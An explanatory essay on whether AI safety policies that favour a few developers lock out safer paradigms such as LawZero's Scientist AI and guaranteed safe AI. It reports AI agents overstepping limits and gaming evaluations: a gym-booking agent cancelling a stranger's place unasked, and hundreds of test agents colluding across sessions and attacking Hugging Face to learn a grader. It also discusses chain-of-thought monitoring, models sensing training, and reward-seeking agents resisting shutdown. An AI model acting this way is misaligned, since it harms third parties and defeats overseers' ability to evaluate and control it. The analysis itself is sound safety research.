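# Do AI safety policies that favor a few developers shut out safer kinds of AI?

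## What the policies are and why they might shut out other kinds of AI

Governments that worry about dangerous AI can try to control who builds it. They can require a company to get approval before it trains a large model, attach legal duties to models above a certain size, or fund a developer they trust. Such measures can leave advanced AI to fewer developers, intentionally or not. A rule or programme with this effect is a *concentration-favoring policy*. Supporters think that a few developers are easier to oversee than many. Critics think that these policies entrench today's way of building AI and might prevent a safer way from ever being tried.

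LawZero is the kind of developer that critics worry these policies might shut out. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit laboratory in Montreal in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. Unlike most models, which imitate people, its Scientist AI will explain data and propose hypotheses, and it will have no memory or goals, according to LawZero (2025). By July 2026 the laboratory had a formal safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026).

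Suppose LawZero wanted to train Scientist AI at the scale of the largest language models, in a country that requires a permit for this. Officials wrote the application with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, so they ask for results from tests of how the model behaves as an agent, and for evidence that reinforcement learning has not taught it to deceive. Half of the questions make little sense for a system without goals, and the rest require a compliance department that LawZero does not have. The officials might refuse the permit, or take so long that the donors lose patience.

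None of this has happened to LawZero. According to Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million in September 2026. The permit story is a concern about what certain rules could do, and it would need a lot of support to be an argument against them.

### What counts as another kind of AI

A *paradigm* is a basic way of building AI, with its own training method, hardware, skills and safety techniques. In the *current paradigm*, developers pretrain large neural networks on vast data, mostly text, and then shape them with further training such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for good results. An *alternative paradigm* differs in how the system learns, reasons or acts. A new company that trains a chatbot in the usual way is still working in the current paradigm. An *incumbent* is a company at or near the front of the current paradigm. An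 *entrant* is any developer, new or old, that tries to bring a new system or paradigm into use.

People define the current paradigm very differently. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines it broadly, as whatever builds on more computation and data, on learning and search, and on better algorithms for both. The plan gives two examples of what falls outside the paradigm: systems that hardly learn at all and the uploading of human minds into computers. By that definition, Scientist AI probably falls inside, and almost nothing under development falls outside for a policy to shut out.

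*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) defines mainstream AI more narrowly, as models that generate text by predicting it one piece at a time. Under this definition, the alternatives include systems such as Dreamer 4, Genie 2 and JEPA, which learn to predict a compact internal description of the world. The narrower definition suits a question about safety better, because two neural networks can fail in quite different ways if one pursues goals and the other does not. But when a writer claims that no serious alternatives exist, it helps to check which definition they are using.

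### Three kinds of policy

*Licensing* means that a developer or a model needs official approval before training or release. In the United States, it is still a proposal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and model reviews in place. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as a permit system.

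A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Training computation is measured in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation. California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* specifies that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the legislation in all three states as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A *compute cap* is much stricter, because nobody may exceed it, whereas developers may exceed a threshold if they meet the legal duties.

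A *state-backed champion* is a company or project that a government favors with money, computing power, contracts or legal privilege. Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models, is an example. In March 2025, Canada finalized up to C$240 million for the company's C$725 million computing project (Government of Canada, 2025). That August, it signed an agreement with Cohere to explore the use of AI across the public service (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). Canada later joined Germany in backing LawZero, so one government can fund both the current paradigm and a rival to it within two years.

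### The two claims

Supporters of concentration argue first that regulators can oversee only a few developers. A regulator with a few dozen competent engineers can place staff in three laboratories, but not in thirty. If a test reveals something alarming, three chief executives may agree to stop, but each additional rival is another who might refuse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers the extreme case of a single project, explains why a developer might refuse. Projects that expect a competitor to build AGI first have reason to hurry, and may neglect safety as a result. Having fewer projects also gives thieves fewer places to steal a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run a trained model.

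Google DeepMind's plan may contain the best technical reason for the supporters' view. Its defenses against misuse rest on the assumption that dangerous abilities will appear in frontier models from centralized development. If a bad actor could easily rebuild the dangerous component without its safeguards, safeguards on the original would protect nobody. On this view, concentration makes safety measures easier to check, and some of them would not work without it.

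The critics' first concern is a loss of variety. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* acknowledges that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum, but argues that this momentum also narrows the search, so the field settles on a design that is better than similar ones but may be far from the best. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, warn that when thousands of apps run on one model, a situation they call monoculture, a single flaw exposes all of them. They were writing in the GPT-4 era about a single model behind many products. A flaw common to a whole paradigm would affect even more systems, though that goes beyond what they argued.

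The critics also object to who writes the rules, because the developers that survive have the experts and money to advise legislators, and the safety tests they know are the ones that suit their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lobbying for licences regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* names OpenAI and Anthropic among those who have lobbied for developer licensing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks alleged that Anthropic had drafted a bill whose threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller startups. Such lobbying is evidence that incumbents want a say, but it does not establish that the resulting rules fit only their methods. A company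 may also ask for regulation because it believes its product is dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that licensing would work for a few years at most, because training costs keep falling and people who ignore the law would train anyway. If they are right, licensing could not keep alternatives out for long either, which is in some tension with the rest of the critics' case. But it would still hold back developers who obey the law. A laboratory like LawZero, which has donors and a public reputation to consider, would wait for its permit while a less scrupulous developer went ahead.

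Critics fear what researchers who study technology call *lock-in*, where one technology stays dominant because switching has become too difficult, even if another would be better. This can happen without anyone intending it or any law requiring it. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes how lock-in can deepen in science, because each tool that makes work within the existing framework more productive also makes that framework harder to leave.

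*Differential technology development* is the principle of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, so that protections arrive before the dangers. Supporters of concentration can cite the call for delay, while critics can cite the support for safer substitutes, which *Differential technology development* (2022) counts as risk-reducing, by analogy with low-emission technologies. Scientist AI could serve the principle in two ways. As a monitor that blocks bad outputs from other companies' models, it is a safety device for the current paradigm and succeeds only if the incumbents adopt it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero also hopes to build it into an alternative to today's systems, which would compete with the incumbents.

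### Companies are not paradigms

Much of the argument about concentration is about the number of companies, while the worry about safer AI is about the number of paradigms. Suppose nine companies train large language models and a tenth tries something else. A policy that drives out six of the nine leaves four companies and both paradigms. A policy that drives out only the tenth leaves nine companies and one paradigm. Anyone hoping for a safer kind of AI should prefer the first policy, even though an antitrust lawyer would much prefer the second.

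Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the push for scale had led everyone to do the same thing, and that there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Another company doing the same thing adds competition, and perhaps lowers prices, but it doesn't add a new approach.

A new approach doesn't always need a new company, either. Google DeepMind trains the Gemini language models and also built Genie 2 and Dreamer 4. A licensing rule would do little to hinder projects like those, because DeepMind has plenty of lawyers and computers. Management could still end them, and it might hesitate to move to another paradigm because, according to DeepMind's own safety plan, such a move could strand the investments a developer has made in the current one.

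### What the lock-out argument has to establish

The claim that a concentration-favoring policy costs the world a safer kind of AI depends on a chain of four links:

1. The policy raises an entrant's costs.
2. Developers therefore try fewer alternatives.
3. One alternative that would have matured and found users does not.
4. That alternative would have been safer than what people use in its place.

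The argument fails if any link fails, so it can be improbable even when each link looks plausible. Suppose, using invented figures, that the links have chances of 80, 50, 20 and 50 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 4 percent. A 4 percent chance of losing a much safer form of a very powerful technology may still deserve a regulator's attention, but it is far below the 80 percent one might estimate after looking only at the added costs. Other objections to concentration do not depend on this argument. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would have.

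The effect of a policy's costs on competition depends on how much they burden entrants compared with incumbents. A $5 million audit would use up a sixth of LawZero's starting money but would be negligible for a company that spends billions. A rule can also favor smaller developers. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, the heavier duties would begin only at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Some concentration also arises without any policy. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) complains that universities already have almost no access to the most advanced systems, though no licensing law caused this.

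Higher costs don't necessarily lead to fewer attempts, at least in early research. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, used two graphics processors, and that the experiments behind the transformer, the design inside today's language models, used no more than 64. Work of that size is far below a threshold of 10^26 operations. Patel objected that the transformer won because people confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So a compute-based rule is more likely to hurt an alternative when developers try to scale it up than during early research, although investors who foresee trouble later may decline to fund the early work.

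The third link depends on what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe. Most unusual designs fail for reasons unrelated to policy, and blocking a design that would have failed anyway does no harm. In its April 2025 plan, Google DeepMind reported finding no alternative, even at an early stage, that came close to competing with the current paradigm. The plan defines that paradigm broadly, which makes the finding less surprising.

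An unusual AI design is not necessarily safer than current ones. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its plan that many of its safety measures would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm took over. An alternative would therefore have to be safe enough to make up for the loss of what researchers have learned about controlling current systems.

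## Judging whether an alternative kind of AI would be safer

Anyone who claims that one kind of AI is safer than another should be able to name an accident it would prevent. A small accident happened in Australia in 2026, when a user asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this by removing the first person on the list. The user had not asked for that and told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not. Lu and Bengio (2026) discuss this case in *AI Safety*, along with several much more serious ones.

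A different kind of AI might not have tried to help its user at a stranger's expense, but the gym's booking system would still have had a flaw that a patient human could have exploited just as well.

### Four tests for a safer paradigm

Judging whether an alternative kind of AI would be safer starts with identifying which failures it would remove. In the worst incident that Lu and Bengio describe, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly separate test sessions exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service for installing software. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's grader worked. In three incidents at Anthropic, a configuration error had left test machines connected to the internet, and agents broke into real organizations by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. Lu and Bengio attribute the cheating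 and deception mainly to the models, and the weak passwords and faulty isolation to the systems around them. A new kind of AI should therefore get credit only for removing failures that come from the model itself.

The improvement also has to last as the system becomes more capable. A small prototype may behave well only because it can't do much. Its designers need a reason to expect it to stay safe with far more computing power, and preferably experiments at several sizes.

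A safer alternative also has to compete with existing systems. If it does half the work at twice the price, most customers will keep using the more dangerous system. A monitor for other companies' models has an easier task because it doesn't need to replace them, but it still has to be good enough to catch their harmful behavior.

Finally, a design that is safe only without goals or tools offers less protection than its designers might hope, because somebody will probably try to add them. Language models are a precedent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, but that developers usually give it goals through further training. Even without that training, a user can write a goal into the prompt and carry out whatever the model suggests.

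### Guaranteed safe AI: no action without a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests can reveal a failure but can't show that none remain. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes requiring a quantitative guarantee instead, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

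The guarantee comes from three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that the AI meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order, and it might work like this:

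1. People write the specification, for example that the chance of a sequence helping someone to make a pathogen must stay below a very small number.
2. Scientists build a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, perhaps with help from AI.
3. An AI system proposes a sequence.
4. The verifier tries to prove that, according to the world model, the sequence meets the specification.
5. The machine makes the sequence only if the verifier succeeds.

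Nobody has to understand or trust the AI that proposed the sequence. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, and people can inspect that code.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests and automated attacks on a model are at the lower levels. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has not covered. At level 9 it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read.

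By these standards, guaranteed safe AI is mainly a new way of deploying AI, not of building it. The system that makes the proposals can be an ordinary large language model. For example, the paper suggests using GPT-4 or Claude to translate code, with a proof that the translation is correct. An incumbent could therefore adopt the approach without changing the kind of AI it builds. The approach is more radical when developers also replace neural networks with software they can verify, which the paper mentions as a complementary option.

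The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan of *n* steps that passes the verifier is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With a hypothetical error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a plan of 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to about 37 percent, so a long plan is worth verifying only if the model is very accurate.

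They also reply that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit. The paper concedes that an accurate model of human behavior would amount to an artificial general intelligence, and that people might be unable to interpret it. It proposes instead to list a range of things a person might do and require a proof that covers all of them. That requirement could severely restrict what the AI does. For example, a household robot that has to be provably safe whatever a child does might have to stay still most of the time.

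Writing the specification is also difficult. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice, and a convenient substitute may fail once a capable system optimizes for it. Defenders reply that nearly every approach to AI safety requires people to specify what they want from the system, and that AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. That is a fair reply, but people may trust a proof about a bad specification more than an ordinary test they know is incomplete.

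Progress has been clearest on the verifier. In 2024, formal proofs about software still took a lot of specialist labor. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, and colleagues reported in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) that off-the-shelf language models could write verified programs for 82 percent of the benchmark's specifications in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Models have since become much better at proofs. But better proofs do little to supply a world model. A program that sorts a list needs almost none, whereas an assistant that gives medical advice needs a model of the patient.

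The approach is more competitive for DNA machines and computer code than for open-ended conversation. Once developers have a specification and a verifier, they can reuse both for new systems at little extra cost, whereas they must repeat expensive tests for each new model. Adding goals and tools poses no special problem, since the approach is already designed for AIs that could be agents. Its weakness is that someone could run the agent without the verifier.

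### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

LawZero's Scientist AI project aims to keep the model from developing unwanted goals in the first place. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues say that agency depends on intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities.

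*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted goals to two parts of today's training and sets out a design that avoids both. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to imitate people, who lie and want to survive. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for getting results, sometimes by methods nobody wanted.

Before training, software rewrites each source as a record of who said what, a process the designers call *contextualization*. If a company states that its product is safe, the software records in the training data that the company made the statement on a certain date. The system has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe. This process is meant to let the system explain what people write without learning to talk as they do.

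The central component, the *Predictor*, then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability obtained by combining initial assumptions with the evidence according to the rules of probability. For harder questions, a component called the *Explainer* suggests intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

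The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers never reward or select a Predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world. It can forecast that a rumor will cause a bank run, but causing the run would not improve its score.

Any agency comes from separate software, the *scaffold*, which proposes actions and queries the Predictor about their effects. In Lu and Bengio's example of a software patch, the Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The scaffold installs the patch only if these estimates meet limits that people have set. The gym agent would have had to query the Predictor about the effect of cancelling a stranger's booking. This check would probably have stopped it, but only if someone had specified that losing a gym place counts as harm.

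The check measures the difference in *log-odds* of harm between acting and doing nothing. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system withholds an answer and 1 in 100 if it releases the answer. Releasing it raises the log-odds by about 2.3, so if the limit is 2, the system withholds the answer.

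#### What the 2026 theorem proves

The main technical result for Scientist AI is a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" here means that the Predictor would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, even with the check in place. The theorem gives an upper limit on this chance:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If all the Predictors that could exist before training are sorted into groups with similar overall error, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

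Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harm occurs only if it wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 percent chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But mistakes in neural networks often have a common cause. A single weakness in detecting slow manipulation could make a Predictor approve nearly all 10,000 replies.

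The paper argues that C should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no reward for causing harm, so it could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. The argument is plausible, but the theorem assumes that C is limited rather than proving it. Given that assumption, the rest of the proof is a few lines of algebra. The paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate R or C directly, and that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but could not by themselves confirm it.

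The guarantee measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, the best estimate from the available data and initial assumptions, rather than by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfect Predictor would miss it. The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors.

Most of the experimental work is still to come. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it, and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

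#### Objections to Scientist AI

One worry is that a system built to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues answer that training uses a fixed set of data, so influencing the world could not improve the current model's score. Later events could enter the data for a future model, but only as ordinary observations. This answer holds only if developers avoid even choosing between two versions of the model by how well each performed after release, which a company competing for customers would badly want to do.

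Publishing a prediction can also make it true, for instance when a forecast changes the result of an election. Several forecasts might each be correct if published, so the choice among them could reflect a hidden preference. In the 2026 design, the scaffold makes that choice by rules that people can audit.

A harder problem is that a model may contain knowledge it does not express. The Explainer reduces this problem by putting intermediate steps into words, and training penalizes steps whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of the Predictor's internal representations might never appear in words, but argue that a hidden goal would still need a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions to cause serious harm. Their argument therefore depends again on R and C.

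The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI directly addresses the test of high capability. It argues that the system should become both more accurate and safer as it grows, because training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. The proposal contrasts this with evidence that larger current models can become more deceptive. Becoming safer with scale would be a major advantage if experiments confirmed it, but for now it is a theoretical expectation.

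Competing will be harder because, according to the proposal, a monitor must be at least as capable as the AI it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the companies whose models it wants to check. It plans to adapt an existing language model as a monitor first and train a Scientist AI from scratch later. The early version would inherit some of that model's imitative behavior, which the later version should avoid.

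Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out each answer and reporting back the results. Another copy of Scientist AI could check the questions and answers for danger, but a person who controlled the system could switch that copy off. The theorem doesn't protect against this misuse, because every prediction might be honest. Bengio and colleagues conclude that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

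### LeCun's world models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to language models on different grounds, mainly that they are a poor route to intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote in 2026, argues that AI should learn new tasks quickly. It recommends self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data without human labels, and world models that let the system plan tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. A world model in this sense is a learned simulator, and it need not come with any proof.

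Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the action whose result scores best. Training cannot change part of the scoring, and LeCun has argued that engineers could build safety rules into that part. Such a system would search for actions that satisfy the rules each time it acted, whereas a chatbot learns from examples to refuse some requests.

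This might remove the failure in which a clever prompt overrides a model's training. But the system is still an agent by design. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, objected in 2023 that LeCun had left the difficult part unsolved. Somebody still has to write a cost function that a very capable planner can't satisfy in a harmful way. The gym agent's plan would have had a low cost under any rule that counted only its user's place in the queue. The evidence for world models so far concerns prediction and planning, and is little help in judging whether fixed cost functions would keep a powerful system safe.

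### Alternatives that could be more dangerous

#### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many of today's models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or another model can read this text and look for signs of planned misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Developers could lose it by changing how models reason.

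The Hugging Face attack illustrates that an AI's readable reasoning can give clear warning of harm, but the warning helps only if someone reads it and acts. Before the attack, one agent wrote that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and others were doing it, and added, "We should continue." According to Lu and Bengio, however, OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorized communication in May and did not recognize the wider risk until July.

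The text may also be misleading. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation that produced the answer, from monitorable reasoning, which an observer can use to detect problems. Evidence that reasoning has one of these properties is not enough to show that it has the other. An incomplete account might still reveal a planned theft, and an accurate one might be too technical for its monitor to follow.

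Some researchers want models to reason without writing text, because producing it takes a lot of computation. In *latent* reasoning, a model's intermediate steps are vectors, lists of numbers inside the network, which it never turns into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether this makes reasoning harder to monitor in mathematics and question answering. Its monitoring methods include probes, small programs that detect patterns in a network's internal activity, and decoders that translate the vectors into text. Latent reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor, though the result depended on the task and the monitor, so the opportunity that Korbak and colleagues described may remain even without the text.

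That result is better than one might have expected, but mathematics problems give a model little reason to hide anything. Success on arithmetic does not show that a probe would catch an agent planning to deceive its monitor, which is a harder case. Until probes are tested on such agents, a move to latent reasoning would replace a monitoring method that already works some of the time with one that might work.

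An incumbent could make this change as easily as an entrant and would have a financial reason to, so a policy that kept new companies out would not keep AI reasoning readable.

#### Learning like a brain

Byrnes worries about a kind of AI that does not exist yet. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the human brain into a large part that learns from experience and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. The smaller part rewards us for eating when we are hungry. He argues that it also rewards us for things such as the approval of people we admire, and that kindness depends on those rewards.

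An engineer who copied only the learning part would have to write the rewards from scratch. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write rewards that would make such a system care about people, and that the obvious attempts would produce something very competent and indifferent to us. In a 2025 series of posts, he added that a brain-like system might need much less computing power than language models, so a small group could develop one with little warning.

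Part of this concern has theoretical support. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result that an agent that maximizes reward does best, where it can, by seizing control of the reward and protecting itself from being switched off. Language models also go through reinforcement learning, but they first train on a great deal of human text, which may give them some human norms and vices that a system trained mainly on reward would not start with.

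Byrnes could be wrong about the brain, or about how soon anyone will copy it. Neuroscientists may also work out how the social drives function, a problem he studies himself, and a brain-like system could then be safer than a language model. But his argument is a good reason not to treat variety as a benefit in itself. If he is right, a rule that delayed a brain-like learner until someone solved the reward problem would prevent harm, even though it shut out an alternative kind of AI.

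### The value of knowing how a system fails

The best argument for staying with the current kind of AI is that researchers have spent years studying its failures. They know that language models flatter users and cheat on tests, and that cleverly written prompts can get past their safeguards. They also have methods to detect and reduce each problem. At first, nobody would know the faults of a new kind of system, even if it had fewer of them.

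Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the arrival of very powerful AI by 2030 as plausible, so it concentrates on safety measures that developers can quickly apply to the training they already use. It says other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. The plan also depends on capabilities growing without large jumps as developers add computing power and research, so that they can test safety measures on each generation of models and correct their assumptions before the next. A sudden change of paradigm would interrupt that process, and a brain-like system of the kind Byrnes describes might make it unworkable.

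Developers would lose some of their knowledge about language models by switching to another kind of AI, and how much depends on the alternative. Guaranteed safe AI can put a verifier around a language model, so everything developers have learned about that model would still apply. Scientist AI would still use neural networks, so methods for examining their internal activity should carry over, but developers would need to replace tests of how a chatbot responds to pressure. Most of the work on language models might not apply to a brain-like learner.

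Experience with current models also has limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from one of the companies most experienced in testing them. In a study on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues altered the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. One of the alterations, dropout, is also a training technique, so a model might learn to tell when it is in training. If it then behaved differently in use, years of good results would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

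This makes a comparison between paradigms rather uneven, because the current one has a long record that includes serious failures, while the two most developed alternatives have good arguments but few results. On the evidence up to late 2026, guaranteed safe AI has the better case for narrow tasks that people can specify precisely. Scientist AI is more ambitious because it is meant to remove hidden goals from a general system, and it should be tested at large scale before anyone relies on it or rules it out.

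| Approach | Failure it would remove | Evidence so far | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Harmful actions that tests miss | Machine-checked proofs about software; no guarantee for general assistants | Whether people can model the world and specify harm accurately enough |
| Scientist AI | Hidden goals learned from imitation or reward | A 2026 theorem that depends on untested assumptions | Whether dangerous Predictors are really so rare, and whether users would turn it into an agent |
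| LeCun's world models | Prompts that talk a model out of its safety training | Progress in prediction and planning; little on safety | Nobody has written a cost that is safe for a powerful planner |
| Latent reasoning | None; its purpose is to reduce cost | Monitoring sometimes works on mathematics and question answering | Whether monitors could detect deliberate deception |
| Brain-like reinforcement learning | None by default; possibly indifference to people, if researchers can copy human social drives | Theory only, since no such system exists | Nobody knows which rewards would make it care about people |
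| Current paradigm with better safeguards | Known failures such as flattery and cheating, in part | Years of tests and use, including serious incidents in 2026 | Whether good behavior in tests continues in use and at higher capability |

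## Estimating how entrenched today's approach is without any policy

A safer kind of AI could fail even in a country with no AI laws, because its rivals already have the chips, engineers and customers. Critics can fairly blame a policy only for the lock-in it adds. Suppose an alternative had a 10 percent chance of success without a licensing law and a 7 percent chance with one (both figures are invented). The law would account for 3 points of the 93 percent chance of failure, and other causes would account for the remaining 90. Judging a policy therefore requires a rough estimate of how entrenched today's approach would be without it.

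### How an early lead can become permanent

The usual explanation of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, two technologies compete for adopters, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because engineers learn from experience how to improve it. Economists call this *increasing returns*. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reprint his payoff table, part of which looks like this:

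| Previous adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter can get a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, and chooses A. That makes A slightly better for the second adopter, who also chooses it, as does everyone after that. Although each adopter chose the option with the higher payoff at the time, a newcomer after 100 adoptions gets only 20 from A, compared with the 34 they would have gotten from B if the first 100 had chosen it.

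Subsidizing B until it can compete unaided becomes more expensive the longer a government waits. The government would have to pay each newcomer the difference between the two payoffs. At the start, it would need to subsidize 20 people at a total cost of 63. This rises to 37 people and about 207 after 50 people have adopted A, and to 54 people and about 435 after 100. Arthur (1983), using an earlier version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, warned that small subsidies do nothing for a technology this far behind, while large ones can drive out the leading technology.

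A wins every time in that table because it starts out better. In Arthur's full model, chance can also decide the winner. In a small version with invented numbers, half of the adopters value A at 2.5 more than B, the other half value B at 4.5 more than A, and they arrive in random order. Each adoption adds 1 to that technology's value for everyone who comes later. The group as a whole would be better off with B, because B's fans care more. Once A is five adopters ahead, though, even B's fans choose A, and its lead can only grow. B needs a lead of three to win over A's fans. Until A or B reaches the lead it needs, the gap between them follows a random walk, so A still has a 3 in 8 chance of winning.

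One extra adopter for A at the beginning would raise that chance to 4 in 8. Once A is five ahead, an extra adopter makes no difference. A policy that handicaps alternatives can therefore do real damage before one approach is locked in, but very little afterward. The stronger critics' evidence that the current paradigm is already locked in, the less harm they can attribute to a new law.

### Whether investors would undo the lock-in

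Liebowitz and Margolis object that the model leaves out everyone who could profit from fixing the problem. If a company owned B, it could pay early adopters to use it and recover the money later. Buyers who expected 100 others to follow them would also choose B from the start. The model excludes both because nobody in it owns a technology and no buyer's payoff depends on later choices. Its result also requires the technology that starts out worse to improve faster, which may be uncommon.

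However, Arthur found in 1989 that expectations can make lock-in worse, because people who expect a technology to win have another reason to choose it.

The historical evidence for lock-in is weaker than its fame suggests. Arthur's 1983 paper mentions the Dvorak keyboard, which was reportedly 35 percent faster than the standard QWERTY layout but hardly used. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most claims of its superiority to its inventor, August Dvorak, who also supervised the US Navy study cited as proof. Sony's Beta video format had a two-year head start but lost to VHS because a VHS tape could hold a whole film.

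They also think that lock-in counts as a market failure only if a better option was known and a remedy would have been worth its cost. By that standard, nobody can yet call the lack of adoption of Scientist AI a market failure, because nobody knows whether it works.

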